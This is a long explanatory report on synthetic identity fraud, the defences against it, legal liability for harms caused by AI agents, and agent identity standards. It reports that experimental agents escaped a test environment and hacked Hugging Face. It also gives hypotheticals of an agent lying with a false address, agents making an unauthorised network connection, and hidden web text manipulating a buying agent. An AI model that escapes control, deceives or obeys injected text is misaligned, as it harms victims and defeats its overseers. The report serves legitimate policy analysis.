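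TransUnion's *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a guide for British companies, estimates that there are 5 million synthetic identities in the UK, but the calculation described in its footnote doesn't support that figure. According to the footnote, TransUnion applied an exposure rate of 0.079 percent from one high-street bank to a population of about 69 million, which gives about 55,000. A rate of 7.9 percent would roughly produce the published estimate, but it would also mean one synthetic identity for every 13 people in the country, children included. Even with the right percentage, one bank's customers are a weak basis for a national total.

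Independent estimates are hard to find. The Federal Reserve took its estimate from Auriemma. FinCEN's 2017 assessment, whose title puts losses in the tens of millions of dollars, relied on reports mostly from one bank, so its figure is best read as a minimum. Even after a long investigation of the New Jersey ring, some industry experts guessed that losses were about five times what prosecutors had confirmed.

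## Which defences reduced the fraud, and how did fraudsters adapt?

Most of the evidence is indirect, because banks that could not measure their losses also struggled to measure how much their defences saved. It suggests that lenders have become better at rejecting applications from invented people. Fraudsters have responded by removing bad debts from the credit records of old identities, buying accounts that have already passed the checks, and using more real people's details.

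### What the law requires a bank to check

The US customer identification rule requires banks to collect a new customer's basic details, including an address, and to verify the customer's identity as far as is reasonable and practical. Banks may choose among various methods and sources, including other companies' data, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024).

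Sam supplied both the details on his application and those in his credit bureau file, so they match, and a bank can follow the rule and still accept him. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) explains that a compliant check validates fixed details, all of which an applicant can falsify. A careful bank would also ask the Social Security Administration whether it ever issued his Social Security number to anyone called Sam, but the rule lets the bank rely on the bureau's file alone.

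The rule may soon change. A May 2026 executive order gave the Treasury and the financial regulators until mid-November to consider stronger identification requirements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Collecting more details of the same kind would do little to stop Sam's inventor, who can supply those too.

### Asking the agency that issues the numbers

Section 215 of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 directed the Social Security Administration to let lenders check Social Security numbers electronically. The agency launched this service, called electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV), for a pilot group in June 2020 and opened it to all eligible firms in February 2022.

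A bank sends the applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number, and the service returns a "yes" if all three match the agency's records and a "no" if they don't. It also warns the bank if the number's holder has died. Sam gets a "no" because his number belongs to a child with a different name. An applicant with an unissued number also gets a "no", and one who has altered a few digits of his own number usually does too. In principle, eCBSV can detect synthetic identities made in any of these three ways.

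The service can't detect an impostor who has a real adult's name, birth date and number, because it doesn't check whether the applicant is that adult. The agency's user agreement forbids firms from advertising the service as identity verification.

It is also open only to financial institutions and firms working for them, so a phone company cannot use it. The customer must sign a consent form, on paper or electronically. According to the Federal Reserve, lenders cannot use it to check existing customers, so an identity like Sam's, with four cards opened before the launch, could have kept them all.

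Cost also discouraged lenders, because the 2018 act makes users pay for the whole service. The Social Security Administration had once projected 123 users and 1.1 billion checks a year, but by the 2023 fiscal year GAO counted 25 direct users making 76.8 million. The agency raised its fees to spread the cost over this smaller group, then cut them in April 2025, according to its *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025).

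| | December 2019 | July 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest annual fee | $400 | $7,000 | $5,100 |
| Highest annual fee | $860,000 | $8.25 million | $5.88 million |
| Annual fee for 7 million checks | $276,500 | $4.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Direct users expected | 123 | 20 | 21 |
| Checks expected per year | 1.1 billion | 65 million | 68 million |

More lenders benefit than the small number of direct users suggests. Most direct users are credit bureaus or other service providers, and in 2023 they ran checks for about 946 financial institutions. But several firms told GAO that they responded to the higher fees by checking only their riskier customers or products. These firms may not check Sam, because a patient fraudster works hard to make Sam look low-risk.

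A "no" was also hard to interpret, because it could indicate fraud, a typing error or a married name. Ten of the 16 firms GAO interviewed complained that they could not tell which. Social Security Administration officials replied that more detail might help fraudsters work out how the matching worked. But in March 2025 the agency promised better results for failed matches (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), and its *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* now describes a "no" that identifies which detail failed to match.

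No one knows whether eCBSV has reduced the fraud. In 2022 the agency stopped tracking even the number of users, and officials told GAO that their main goal was to recover the development costs. GAO suggested tracking the yearly change in the synthetic identity fraud that banks report. That would be a start, but a bank that mistakes Sam for an unlucky borrower would not report him. In 2026 SentiLink found a small fall in synthetic applications, which is consistent with the service working but has other possible explanations.

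### Behaviour, connections and traces of a life

Other defences check whether a customer behaves and lives like a real person. Some lenders now use models trained on known synthetic identities instead of stolen cards. One credit union told the Federal Reserve that its tool had flagged about 85 percent of synthetic applications in early tests. If the credit union knew which applications were synthetic, that is a great improvement on the older models. But the result is hard to judge without knowing how many honest applicants the tool also flagged.

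Banks can also use models to monitor accounts after they open. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* recommends looking for signs of a bust-out in progress: balances that jump on several accounts at once, shrinking payments and a burst of new applications. This is difficult because a bust-out can happen quickly. Sam's took two weeks, and no single bank could see his balances at the other three as they rose.

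Experts in 2017 urged the use of link analysis, the search for accounts that share phones, addresses and other details. It is most useful once a lender has recognised one bust-out as fraud, because the lender can then look for other accounts with the same details. The Federal Reserve interviewed a service provider that did this across hundreds of institutions.

Fraud rings have adapted to defences that look for shared details. Socure's *Fraudsters are Changing the Playbook* (2026) describes "identity farms" that acquire email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses in bulk, let them age, and avoid visible links between them. Socure sells fraud detection, so it has a reason to make rival methods look outdated, but it admits that its own advantage is temporary. The change is also plausible, because a ring that shares 1,800 addresses among 7,000 identities is now easy to find. Keeping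 the identities separate does, however, make the fraud slower and more expensive.

TransUnion also looks for the public records that most people accumulate. In research that Financial IT published in September 2025, the company found that 30 to 50 percent of synthetic identities had no known relatives and no registered vehicle. An identity lacking both was up to seven times as likely to be synthetic. Missing voter and property records were warning signs too.

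But at least half of the synthetic identities did not show that combination, so a lender relying on it would miss them. Synthetic identities are also rare. If 0.7 percent of applicants are synthetic, which is within SentiLink's range, then an applicant who is seven times as likely to be synthetic has about a 5 percent chance of being so, and roughly 19 of every 20 applicants with the warning sign would be real. TransUnion's head of fraud acknowledged that such traces are "not a definitive solution" and cannot confirm on their own that someone is genuine.

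### Documents, faces and shared files

A lender can ask an online applicant to photograph an identity document and take a live picture or short video of their face, which software then compares with the document. This check is harder to pass with an invented identity, because an invented person has no genuine document or face. But the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) warns that criminals use face-swapping software to defeat it, and that checks without human supervision are especially vulnerable.

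Between January and August 2025, the security firm Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts to get deepfake images past one financial institution's face checks, according to Proof's *The Fraud Files* (2026). This count of attempts is evidence that criminals consider the checks worth attacking, but we can infer little from it about how often the checks fail.

Prices provide better evidence that face checks work. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security* describes a five-day review of 25 criminal markets and forums by AMLTRIX, which studies money laundering. Cryptocurrency accounts that had already passed verification sold for $200 to $400, almost ten times the price of raw identity data. AMLTRIX says buyers pay more because criminals who attempt the checks themselves often fail. Part of the premium may pay for the seller's time, but buyers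 would be unlikely to pay so much to avoid a check that anyone could pass. The sales also show that some sellers do get through the checks.

Document checks create their own risk, because the companies that perform them handle so many documents. Vigna (2026), in *IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI*, reports the theft of 153 million driver's licences from one such company. Digital licences may help in the long run, since a bank can check the issuing state's digital signature instead of judging a photograph. In September 2026 US regulators issued guidance confirming that banks may accept them. The guidance does not alter existing legal requirements, according to the credit union regulator (NCUA, 2026).

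Lenders can also warn one another. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets participating institutions share customer information when they suspect money laundering or certain related crimes. The Federal Reserve found in 2020 that some institutions were unsure whether the provision covered fraud, and that others worried about privacy or losing an edge over competitors. In June 2026 the Treasury allowed banks to share such information more freely and in real time, according to WFTV.

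But sharing can spread mistakes as well as warnings. PYMNTS's *Banks Target Repeat Checks That Drive Customers Away* (2026) reports that a pilot scheme, which FinCEN is observing, will test whether banks and financial technology firms can reuse identity checks that another firm has completed. This would save honest customers some paperwork. If the first firm had accepted Sam, though, firms that reused its check would accept him too.

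### Credit washing

After the banks wrote off Sam's $45,000 in debts, his credit file was worthless to the fraudster. Credit washing can restore it. The fraudster, writing as Sam, tells the credit bureaus that an identity thief ran up the debts. If the bureaus remove them, Sam's file again shows a long record of prompt payment, and the fraudster can use it to borrow more.

The method exploits rules meant for real victims. According to the Federal Reserve, a lender has four days to respond when someone disputes a debt in this way, and the bureau must delete the debt if the lender misses the deadline. Fraudsters therefore send more disputes than lenders can investigate. In 2017, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also removed the requirement for a police report.

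In its October 2026 report on fraud trends, TransUnion found that suppressions of written-off debts at the consumer's request rose 595 percent between January 2024 and June 2026. Some of these consumers really were victims, so the figure is not a count of credit washing, and TransUnion says only that the two are "closely correlated". The rise could also be from a low base, because the company doesn't give the starting number. TransUnion adds in its *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) that its dispute figures may fluctuate with official guidance and consumer behaviour.

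Lenders soon wrote off 12.5 percent of the accounts that people opened after having disputed debts suppressed, compared with 3.7 percent of similar accounts. If thieves had run up most of the suppressed debts, the people who disputed them should have repaid new loans about as well as anyone else. The gap suggests that many of the debts were their own. It does not show how many of these borrowers were invented, because real people can also falsely dispute their own debts.

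Requiring more proof would also slow down the child whose number Sam used, because she will need the same procedure to clear her name when she finds his debts.

### Identities for sale

A fraudster no longer has to spend two years building a synthetic identity like Sam. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Dark Web Revealed* (2026) describes online "superstores" that sell bank accounts ready to pass KYC checks, fraud kits, and tutorials for beginners. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports complete synthetic identities for as little as $200, but Group-IB found ready-to-use ones for up to $15.

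The two prices are probably for different goods. An invented name with matching documents is cheap to produce, particularly with AI, but an identity with years of credit history takes time and money to build. Advertised prices are also unreliable. AMLTRIX judged that the most expensive listings, such as British or Irish passports at over $2,500, were often scams aimed at other criminals.

The person who builds the credit history can now sell it to someone else, who carries out the bust-out. This trade weakens any defence that relies on the fraudster's impatience. An investigator who catches the buyer may learn nothing about the seller.

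### Back to real people

In 2020 the Federal Reserve's experts predicted that better checks on new accounts, including eCBSV, would push fraudsters back towards conventional identity theft. They expected fraudsters to apply with a real person's name, birth date and Social Security number but give their own phone number and address. Such an application passes eCBSV because every detail the service checks is true.

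Recent reports fit the prediction. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) cites research by Socure that found offenders exploiting genuine identities to evade traditional checks. Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing* reports that the consultancy Javelin found identity fraud losses had stabilised but fraud on new accounts had surged. Neither finding proves that eCBSV caused the shift. Fraudsters might have switched to real identities anyway, because data breaches have made them cheap to buy and AI has made them easier to use.

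If the shift is real, the defences have still partly succeeded. A stolen identity has an owner who may notice and complain, so the fraudster has less time than he had with Sam. But the shift also moves the harm from banks to individuals. Anyone designing a register of AI agents' principals should expect a similar response. If the register confirms only that each principal exists, people who want to avoid responsibility will use the names of real people, with or without their consent.

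### Honest people who look invented

Most of these defences treat a thin record as suspicious, but many honest people have one. A recent immigrant may have a new Social Security number, no credit history, no relatives in American records and no right to vote. A 19-year-old may have no car, no property and an email address she opened last year. The Federal Reserve warned in 2020 that relying on any one of these signs could disadvantage legitimate customers, such as recent immigrants.

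Some of the warning signs are also becoming less useful over time. The Federal Reserve's list includes a Social Security number issued after 2011. Most Americans get their number soon after birth, so from 2030 nearly every American who turns 18 will have this warning sign.

Even an accurate model can stop more honest people than fraudsters. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a credit card and 700 of them are invented. A model that flags 85 percent of the invented applicants catches 595. If it also flags 2 percent of the real ones, it stops 1,986 honest people, more than three for each invented applicant it catches. The 2 percent is an assumption, because vendors advertise how much fraud they catch far more readily than how many real customers they flag.

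The best evidence about false alarms comes from *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), an audit by the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General. It examined how the agency matches reports from prisons, employers and state governments to its records. Between 2021 and 2025, four of the agency's systems failed to match 1.3 billion of 13.9 billion reports, or 9 percent. The auditors picked 30 failures and found that better matching rules would have resolved all of them. Typical causes were slight differences in the spelling of a first name and reports that gave only half of a double surname.

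The audit did not cover eCBSV, and the auditors chose the 30 cases by judgement instead of at random, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for lenders. But eCBSV compares the same kinds of details, and mistakes over double surnames would disproportionately affect Hispanic applicants. One firm told GAO that it limited its use of eCBSV because it feared turning away legitimate customers.

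Policy can add to the problem. When the Treasury widened data sharing in June 2026, it also gave banks new reasons to share a customer's information, some of them historically tied to immigration status. One reason is that the customer has an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authority issues to people who owe US tax but cannot get a Social Security number. Many of these people got the number so that they could pay their taxes.

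### Would a national identity system help?

Denmark records every resident in a central population register and gives each one a number. Most adults also have a national electronic login. A Danish lender can check that a customer exists and, through the login, that the applicant controls that customer's identity. eCBSV lacks the second check. Britain has long had no national identity card, and TransUnion's *Looking Ahead* describes a British case like Sam's that starts with mobile phone contracts, insurance policies and small loans.

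There is little evidence on how much less synthetic identity fraud Denmark has. The AMLTRIX study offers a rough comparison of prices for stolen identity packs. *Dark web sells UK ID packs to bypass bank biometrics* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Danish and Polish packs usually cost $30 to $40, about the same as British ones at $30 to $35, while American packs cost $45 to $100. Criminals evidently still find Danish identities worth buying. However, these packs are mainly useful for impersonating real people, and a register is better at exposing invented ones. The prices also depend on how many records have leaked and how much money a buyer can hope to steal.

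A register could also help some of the people whom American lenders now suspect. A Danish 19-year-old with no credit history is still in the register, so a lender can treat her as a new borrower without wondering whether she exists. But someone whom the state has failed to register, or has recorded under the wrong name, would have a harder time than in the United States, because she would have fewer other ways to prove who she is.

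## Who is liable today when an AI agent causes harm, and what do reformers propose?

A bank that catches Sam can turn him away, but someone whom an AI agent has already harmed needs a rule that makes another person pay. Today that rule usually comes from ordinary law, which courts and legislatures developed for customers, careless people, employees and faulty goods. Such law works fairly well when everyone knows whose agent caused the harm. But both existing law and the main reform proposals require a defendant who exists, whom the victim can find and who can pay.

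### Orders placed by software

The law is clearest on contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to make a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. It treats the software as a tool, so the person using it owes the price in the contract. The customer whose agent ordered six laptops can't refuse to pay on the grounds that he never saw the order form.

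The answer is less clear if he asked for six laptops and the agent ordered sixty. When a human employee makes that mistake, the shop can usually hold the employer to the deal if the employer gave the shop reason to think the employee had authority. Courts may not reason the same way about software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticises legal scholars for applying a "duck test" that treats software as a legal agent if it looks and acts like one. Firms can also settle the question in advance. JPMorgan makes the client bear an AI agent's losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

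Either way, the shop has to prove whose order it was. If the account is in Sam's name, the man behind it still owes the money, because using a false name does not cancel a debt, but the shop doesn't know who he is.

### Blaming the machine

Victims who have no contract with an agent's principal usually have to show negligence. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

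Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

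The decision carries little weight as a precedent. The tribunal hears small claims, and Air Canada neither explained its argument nor produced the contract terms it relied on. It was also unusually easy to tell whose chatbot it was, since customers used it on the airline's own website.

California has since written a similar principle into statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 and bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the legislator behind the bill, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

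*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not create strict liability and that defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. A developer can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. When an agent does something really new, this argument may work almost as well as the one the law forbids. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether foreseeability is a suitable test for systems that behave so unpredictably.

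AB 316 also does nothing to identify anyone. It takes a defence away from a defendant whom the victim has already brought to court.

### Is an agent like an employee?

Vicarious liability makes employers liable for what their employees do at work. If courts applied it to AI agents, a firm that profits from an agent's work would pay for the agent's mistakes, without arguments about what the firm should have foreseen.

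An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that an AI agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can't commit one. Courts could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. Kolt suggests a rule modelled on vicarious liability, rather than the doctrine itself, for the companies that design, deploy and supervise agents.

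An AI agent can also be harder to trace than an employee. Employers keep contracts, payrolls and tax records, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery van can normally find out who employs the driver. An AI agent has no such records unless someone deliberately creates them.

### Defective software in Europe

Product liability does not require a careless manufacturer or an employee. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate people the product injures, and products now expressly include software. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer.

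Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive, and some are late. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The directive makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

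It also goes further than any other rule described here in dealing with manufacturers that are hard to reach. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if neither exists in the EU, the firm that stored and dispatched the product. If the victim can't identify any responsible firm in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The three-year deadline for suing doesn't start until the victim knows, or should know, which firm is responsible. If every responsible firm is insolvent or has closed, governments can choose to compensate victims through a special scheme.

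These substitutes suit physical goods better than a downloaded agent, which needs no warehouse and may have no importer. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so it provides no claim against a volunteer who writes a free agent.

A bigger limitation for AI agents is that the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for things used only for work. It excludes purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. The shop with six unpaid laptops is a business with a purely financial loss, so it could not claim. Agents are often used to buy, book and move money, so many of their mistakes will fall outside the directive.

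The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want a new law, while a leading centre-right member argues that the EU's AI Act is enough. One Green member wants the law to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes growing concern about harm before commercial release. The product directive offers little help with such harm because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

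### When everyone knows whose agents they were

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, so there was no dispute about whose agents they were when California sued the company on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, left out or removed the protections it builds into public releases, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

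OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other careful labs have had the same failures, OpenAI may look less blameworthy. But the reply could also hurt the company, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every lab knew about.

California knows whom to sue but does not have all the facts. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide detailed information about the incidents. Even if California wins, Hugging Face might not be compensated, because the state is asking for penalties, the surrender of profits and an order to change OpenAI's practices.

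Even a famous company may consist of several legal persons. California named OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "DOES 1-100", placeholders for defendants it may identify later. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT, filed in June, named five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Lawyers can handle these complications because the companies are registered, have assets and turn up in court.

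### When one firm's agent hires another's

Agents increasingly delegate work to agents from other companies, often without any human choosing the combination. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan considers an agent built by Company X that passes a task to Company Y's agent, which then calls Company Z's. Any harm may come from the interaction between the agents rather than from any single agent's output.

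She argues that existing law handles this badly. Product liability rules for components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but X never chose to use Z's agent. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the work, but the user may not know that Z's agent exists. A court could treat all three companies as joint wrongdoers, but the victim would first have to show what each contributed, and most systems keep no adequate record of communications between the agents.

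Srinivasan adds that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence that the AI acted on its own. This slightly overstates the gap. The statute covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so all three should lose the defence. But each can still blame the other two, and the statute does not specify how to divide liability among them.

The choice of rule matters most when one of the companies can't pay. Suppose a hospital loses $90,000 of medicine because three agents gave each other incompatible storage instructions. A court assigns 10 percent of the fault to company X, 30 percent to company Y and 60 percent to company Z, which has no assets. If each company owes only its own share, the hospital recovers $36,000. If the companies are jointly liable, it can collect the full $90,000 from X or Y. California already generally allows this for financial losses,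 and the EU directive requires it for the damage it covers. Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent, here X, is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

Joint liability would give X a good reason to stop its agent from handing work to unfamiliar agents, but it would not help a victim who can't identify any of the companies. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a record of every handoff and a verifiable link from each agent to its developer. The link is needed because even a complete record could end with an agent that nobody admits to having built.

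Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets his AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent recruits many other agents to help. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one or more of them had connected him to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The investigators know who the user is, but he had only tapped "Yes" on his phone.

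### Liability without intentions

Some laws require proof of what a defendant intended or knew. An American senator suing over a false accusation, for example, generally must show that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk. If an agent invents and posts the accusation, the user may have known nothing about it, and the software has no state of mind for the court to examine.

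Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that rules that depend on intent could leave the use of AI free from liability. They propose objective standards instead, under which a court would ask whether the people who built or used the agent took reasonable care, or what consequences they should have foreseen. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* objects that Ayres and Balkin imply that software is an agent in the legal sense. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Ayres and Balkin say explicitly that AI programs are not themselves the responsible actors.

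Their proposal suits disputes like California's, in which the court has to judge a known company's conduct. It helps the shop that sold laptops to Sam much less, because a court can decide how a reasonable customer would have behaved but still has no customer to judge.

Gervais and Nay are more willing to treat an agent's own conduct as intentional in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They separate legal status (whether something is a person with rights) from attribution (whom the law holds responsible for an act). A court could attribute an agent's conduct to a company without treating the agent as a person, much as it already attributes employees' knowledge to their employer. To decide whether the conduct counts as intentional, the court would weigh how far the agent went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how well anyone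 can explain its behaviour, and where it was operating.

Suppose a shop refuses credit to the laptop agent, and the agent opens a second account with a false address. Its persistence and how far it strayed from its instructions would both favour treating the lie as intentional. However, the same facts suggest that the user neither wanted nor knew about the lie. Under the framework, developers, deployers, integrators and users could all be defendants, so it is more useful for deciding whether somebody should be liable for the lie than for deciding who.

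It also depends on a court being able to attribute the act to somebody. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that non-human legal persons have existed for about two thousand years and include corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could locate, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no such officeholder. Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient and that the real problem is enforcement.

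### Duties for the agent itself

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. O'Keefe admits that telling an AI to follow the law today is a bit like telling a cow to, because the law imposes duties only on persons. The paper therefore proposes giving agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights.

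A simpler alternative would be to treat an agent's act as illegal whenever it would be illegal for a human. O'Keefe thinks this comparison will become strained as agents do things no human can, such as holding hundreds of conversations at once or erasing their own memories. It would also fail for laws written only for AI, because a human couldn't break them. Giving agents actual legal duties would also remove the technical obstacle to vicarious liability, since an agent with duties could commit a tort.

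Agents that obey the law might still do harm. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that billions of agents could make rapid decisions that are individually lawful and harmless but destructive in combination. An agent with legal duties but no property also couldn't pay damages, so the victim would still have to seek compensation from its principal, unless the law also let agents run companies with their own assets.

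The proposal is more useful for prevention. An agent that refuses to order laptops under a false name protects the shop, even if the shop never learns who gave the instruction. This works only if the developer trained the agent to refuse and nobody has since undone that training.

### Users or developers

The remaining choice is which humans should pay. According to Arbel and colleagues, Maarten Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) considers how to allocate liability for agents' harms to their human principals. There is a good case for starting with the user, who chose the task, benefits from it, and may be the only person who knew it was risky. But a rule that makes users liable depends more on tracing than any other rule does, because an agent service may have millions of users, and the careless or dishonest ones have the most reason to hide. It is also the rule that Sam, or a straw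 principal, could defeat most easily.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for AI developers, combined with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Weil worries that the worst AI disasters could cost more than any company owns, so the threat of paying for them afterwards deters too little. Punitive damages would charge the developer for that risk earlier, when a related but smaller accident comes to court.

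For example, suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 risk of a related accident costing $50 million. To make the developer face the whole expected cost of the disaster, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. That is 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has held that few awards of ten times or more will be constitutional. The two sides' experts would also dispute the estimate behind the calculation, because the disaster has never happened.

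A rule that holds large developers liable requires the least tracing, whatever the level of damages. A victim who can't tell which of a million customers launched an agent may still be able to show whose model it used, and there are far fewer large developers than users. Large developers also have offices, assets and usually insurance. But honest customers and shareholders would pay for some of the harm done by people like Sam's inventor, and those people would have no more reason to behave well than before.

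The advantage shrinks when a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because strangers can change it and run it on their own computers, leaving the developer no record. It also depends on large firms continuing to do the work. Kolt warns that if courts hold specialised agents to a higher standard of care, well-funded companies may leave that business to poorer ones, whose agents could be less safe. The poorer companies would also be less able to pay damages.

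## What do agent identity standards prove about who is behind an agent?

Several groups are writing technical standards that would help victims trace an agent to its user by having agents carry digital proof of whom they act for. This proof can reliably show that a particular key signed an order, that nobody altered the order afterwards, and that the order was within agreed limits, but not that the person recorded as the key's owner exists or controls the key. For that, a shop has to rely on an earlier check by another firm, and most of the standards set no minimum requirements for that check.

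### Signatures, tokens and credentials

A digital signature uses two linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign an order, her software reduces the text to a number, the order's fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches the order.

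In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key might be the pair 33 and 3, the private key 7, and the order's fingerprint 4. To sign the order, the software raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check the signature, the shop raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder, 4, matches the fingerprint, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the order so that its fingerprint was 5, the check would have failed. A forger could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, but real RSA keys commonly use numbers more than 600 digits long, and nobody has publicly factored one of that size.

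The shop now knows that whoever signed the order had the private key, but not who that was, because a key is only a number and anyone can generate one.

An access token is a digital pass that soon expires. When a traveller lets an online calendar read her flight bookings, the airline's login system gives the calendar a token that works only for that purpose, so the calendar never sees her password. Most such systems use a standard called OAuth 2.0, and a related standard, OpenID Connect, adds information about who logged in. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, like a hotel key card.

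A verifiable credential is a signed statement from an issuer, such as a bank or a government, about a person, firm or agent. When a customer shows one to a shop, the shop checks the issuer's signature, usually without contacting the issuer. The customer can reveal only part of the credential, such as that she is over 18, without giving her date of birth. A valid signature proves only that the issuer made the statement, so the shop still relies on the issuer to have checked carefully that it is true.

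### One purchase, step by step

Ruth runs a design studio and wants her AI agent to order six laptops on thirty days' credit. She logs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for users to other firms, and registers her agent there. She then signs an authorization for the agent to spend up to $6,000 on laptops at one shop before Friday. The agent chooses the laptops and signs the order with its own key. The shop checks the order and sends the laptops, and both the shop and the provider keep records.

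| Step | What it proves | What the shop still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth logs in | Someone controls the account in Ruth's name | Ruth exists and the account is hers |
| Ruth grants authority | Her key signed these limits for this agent | She understood the limits and intended them |
| The agent signs the order | The agent's key signed exactly this order | Nobody has stolen the key or manipulated the agent |
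| The shop checks the order | The signatures match and the order is within the limits | The provider checked Ruth properly and reports cancelled keys promptly |
| The shop and the provider keep records | Which order the shop received, and under which grant | The provider will keep Ruth's details and hand them over if a court asks |

The limits in the signed grant are probably the most useful part for an honest customer. If Ruth's agent tried to order sixty laptops, the total would exceed the $6,000 limit and the shop would refuse the order. Without the grant, the shop would have to guess what Ruth had authorised.

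A valid signature on the order doesn't prove that Ruth wanted what the agent bought. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that tricks the agent into buying a more expensive model than she wanted, still within the $6,000. The signature would still be valid, because the agent did place the order.

Suppose the customer is Sam. The fraudster logs in to an account in Sam's name, registers an agent, signs a grant and lets the agent order the laptops. Every signature matches and the order is within the grant's limits, so the shop's software gets the same results as it did for Ruth. After thirty days nobody pays. The shop can refuse later orders signed with the same key, but the fraudster can generate another key in less than a second.

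### Research designs

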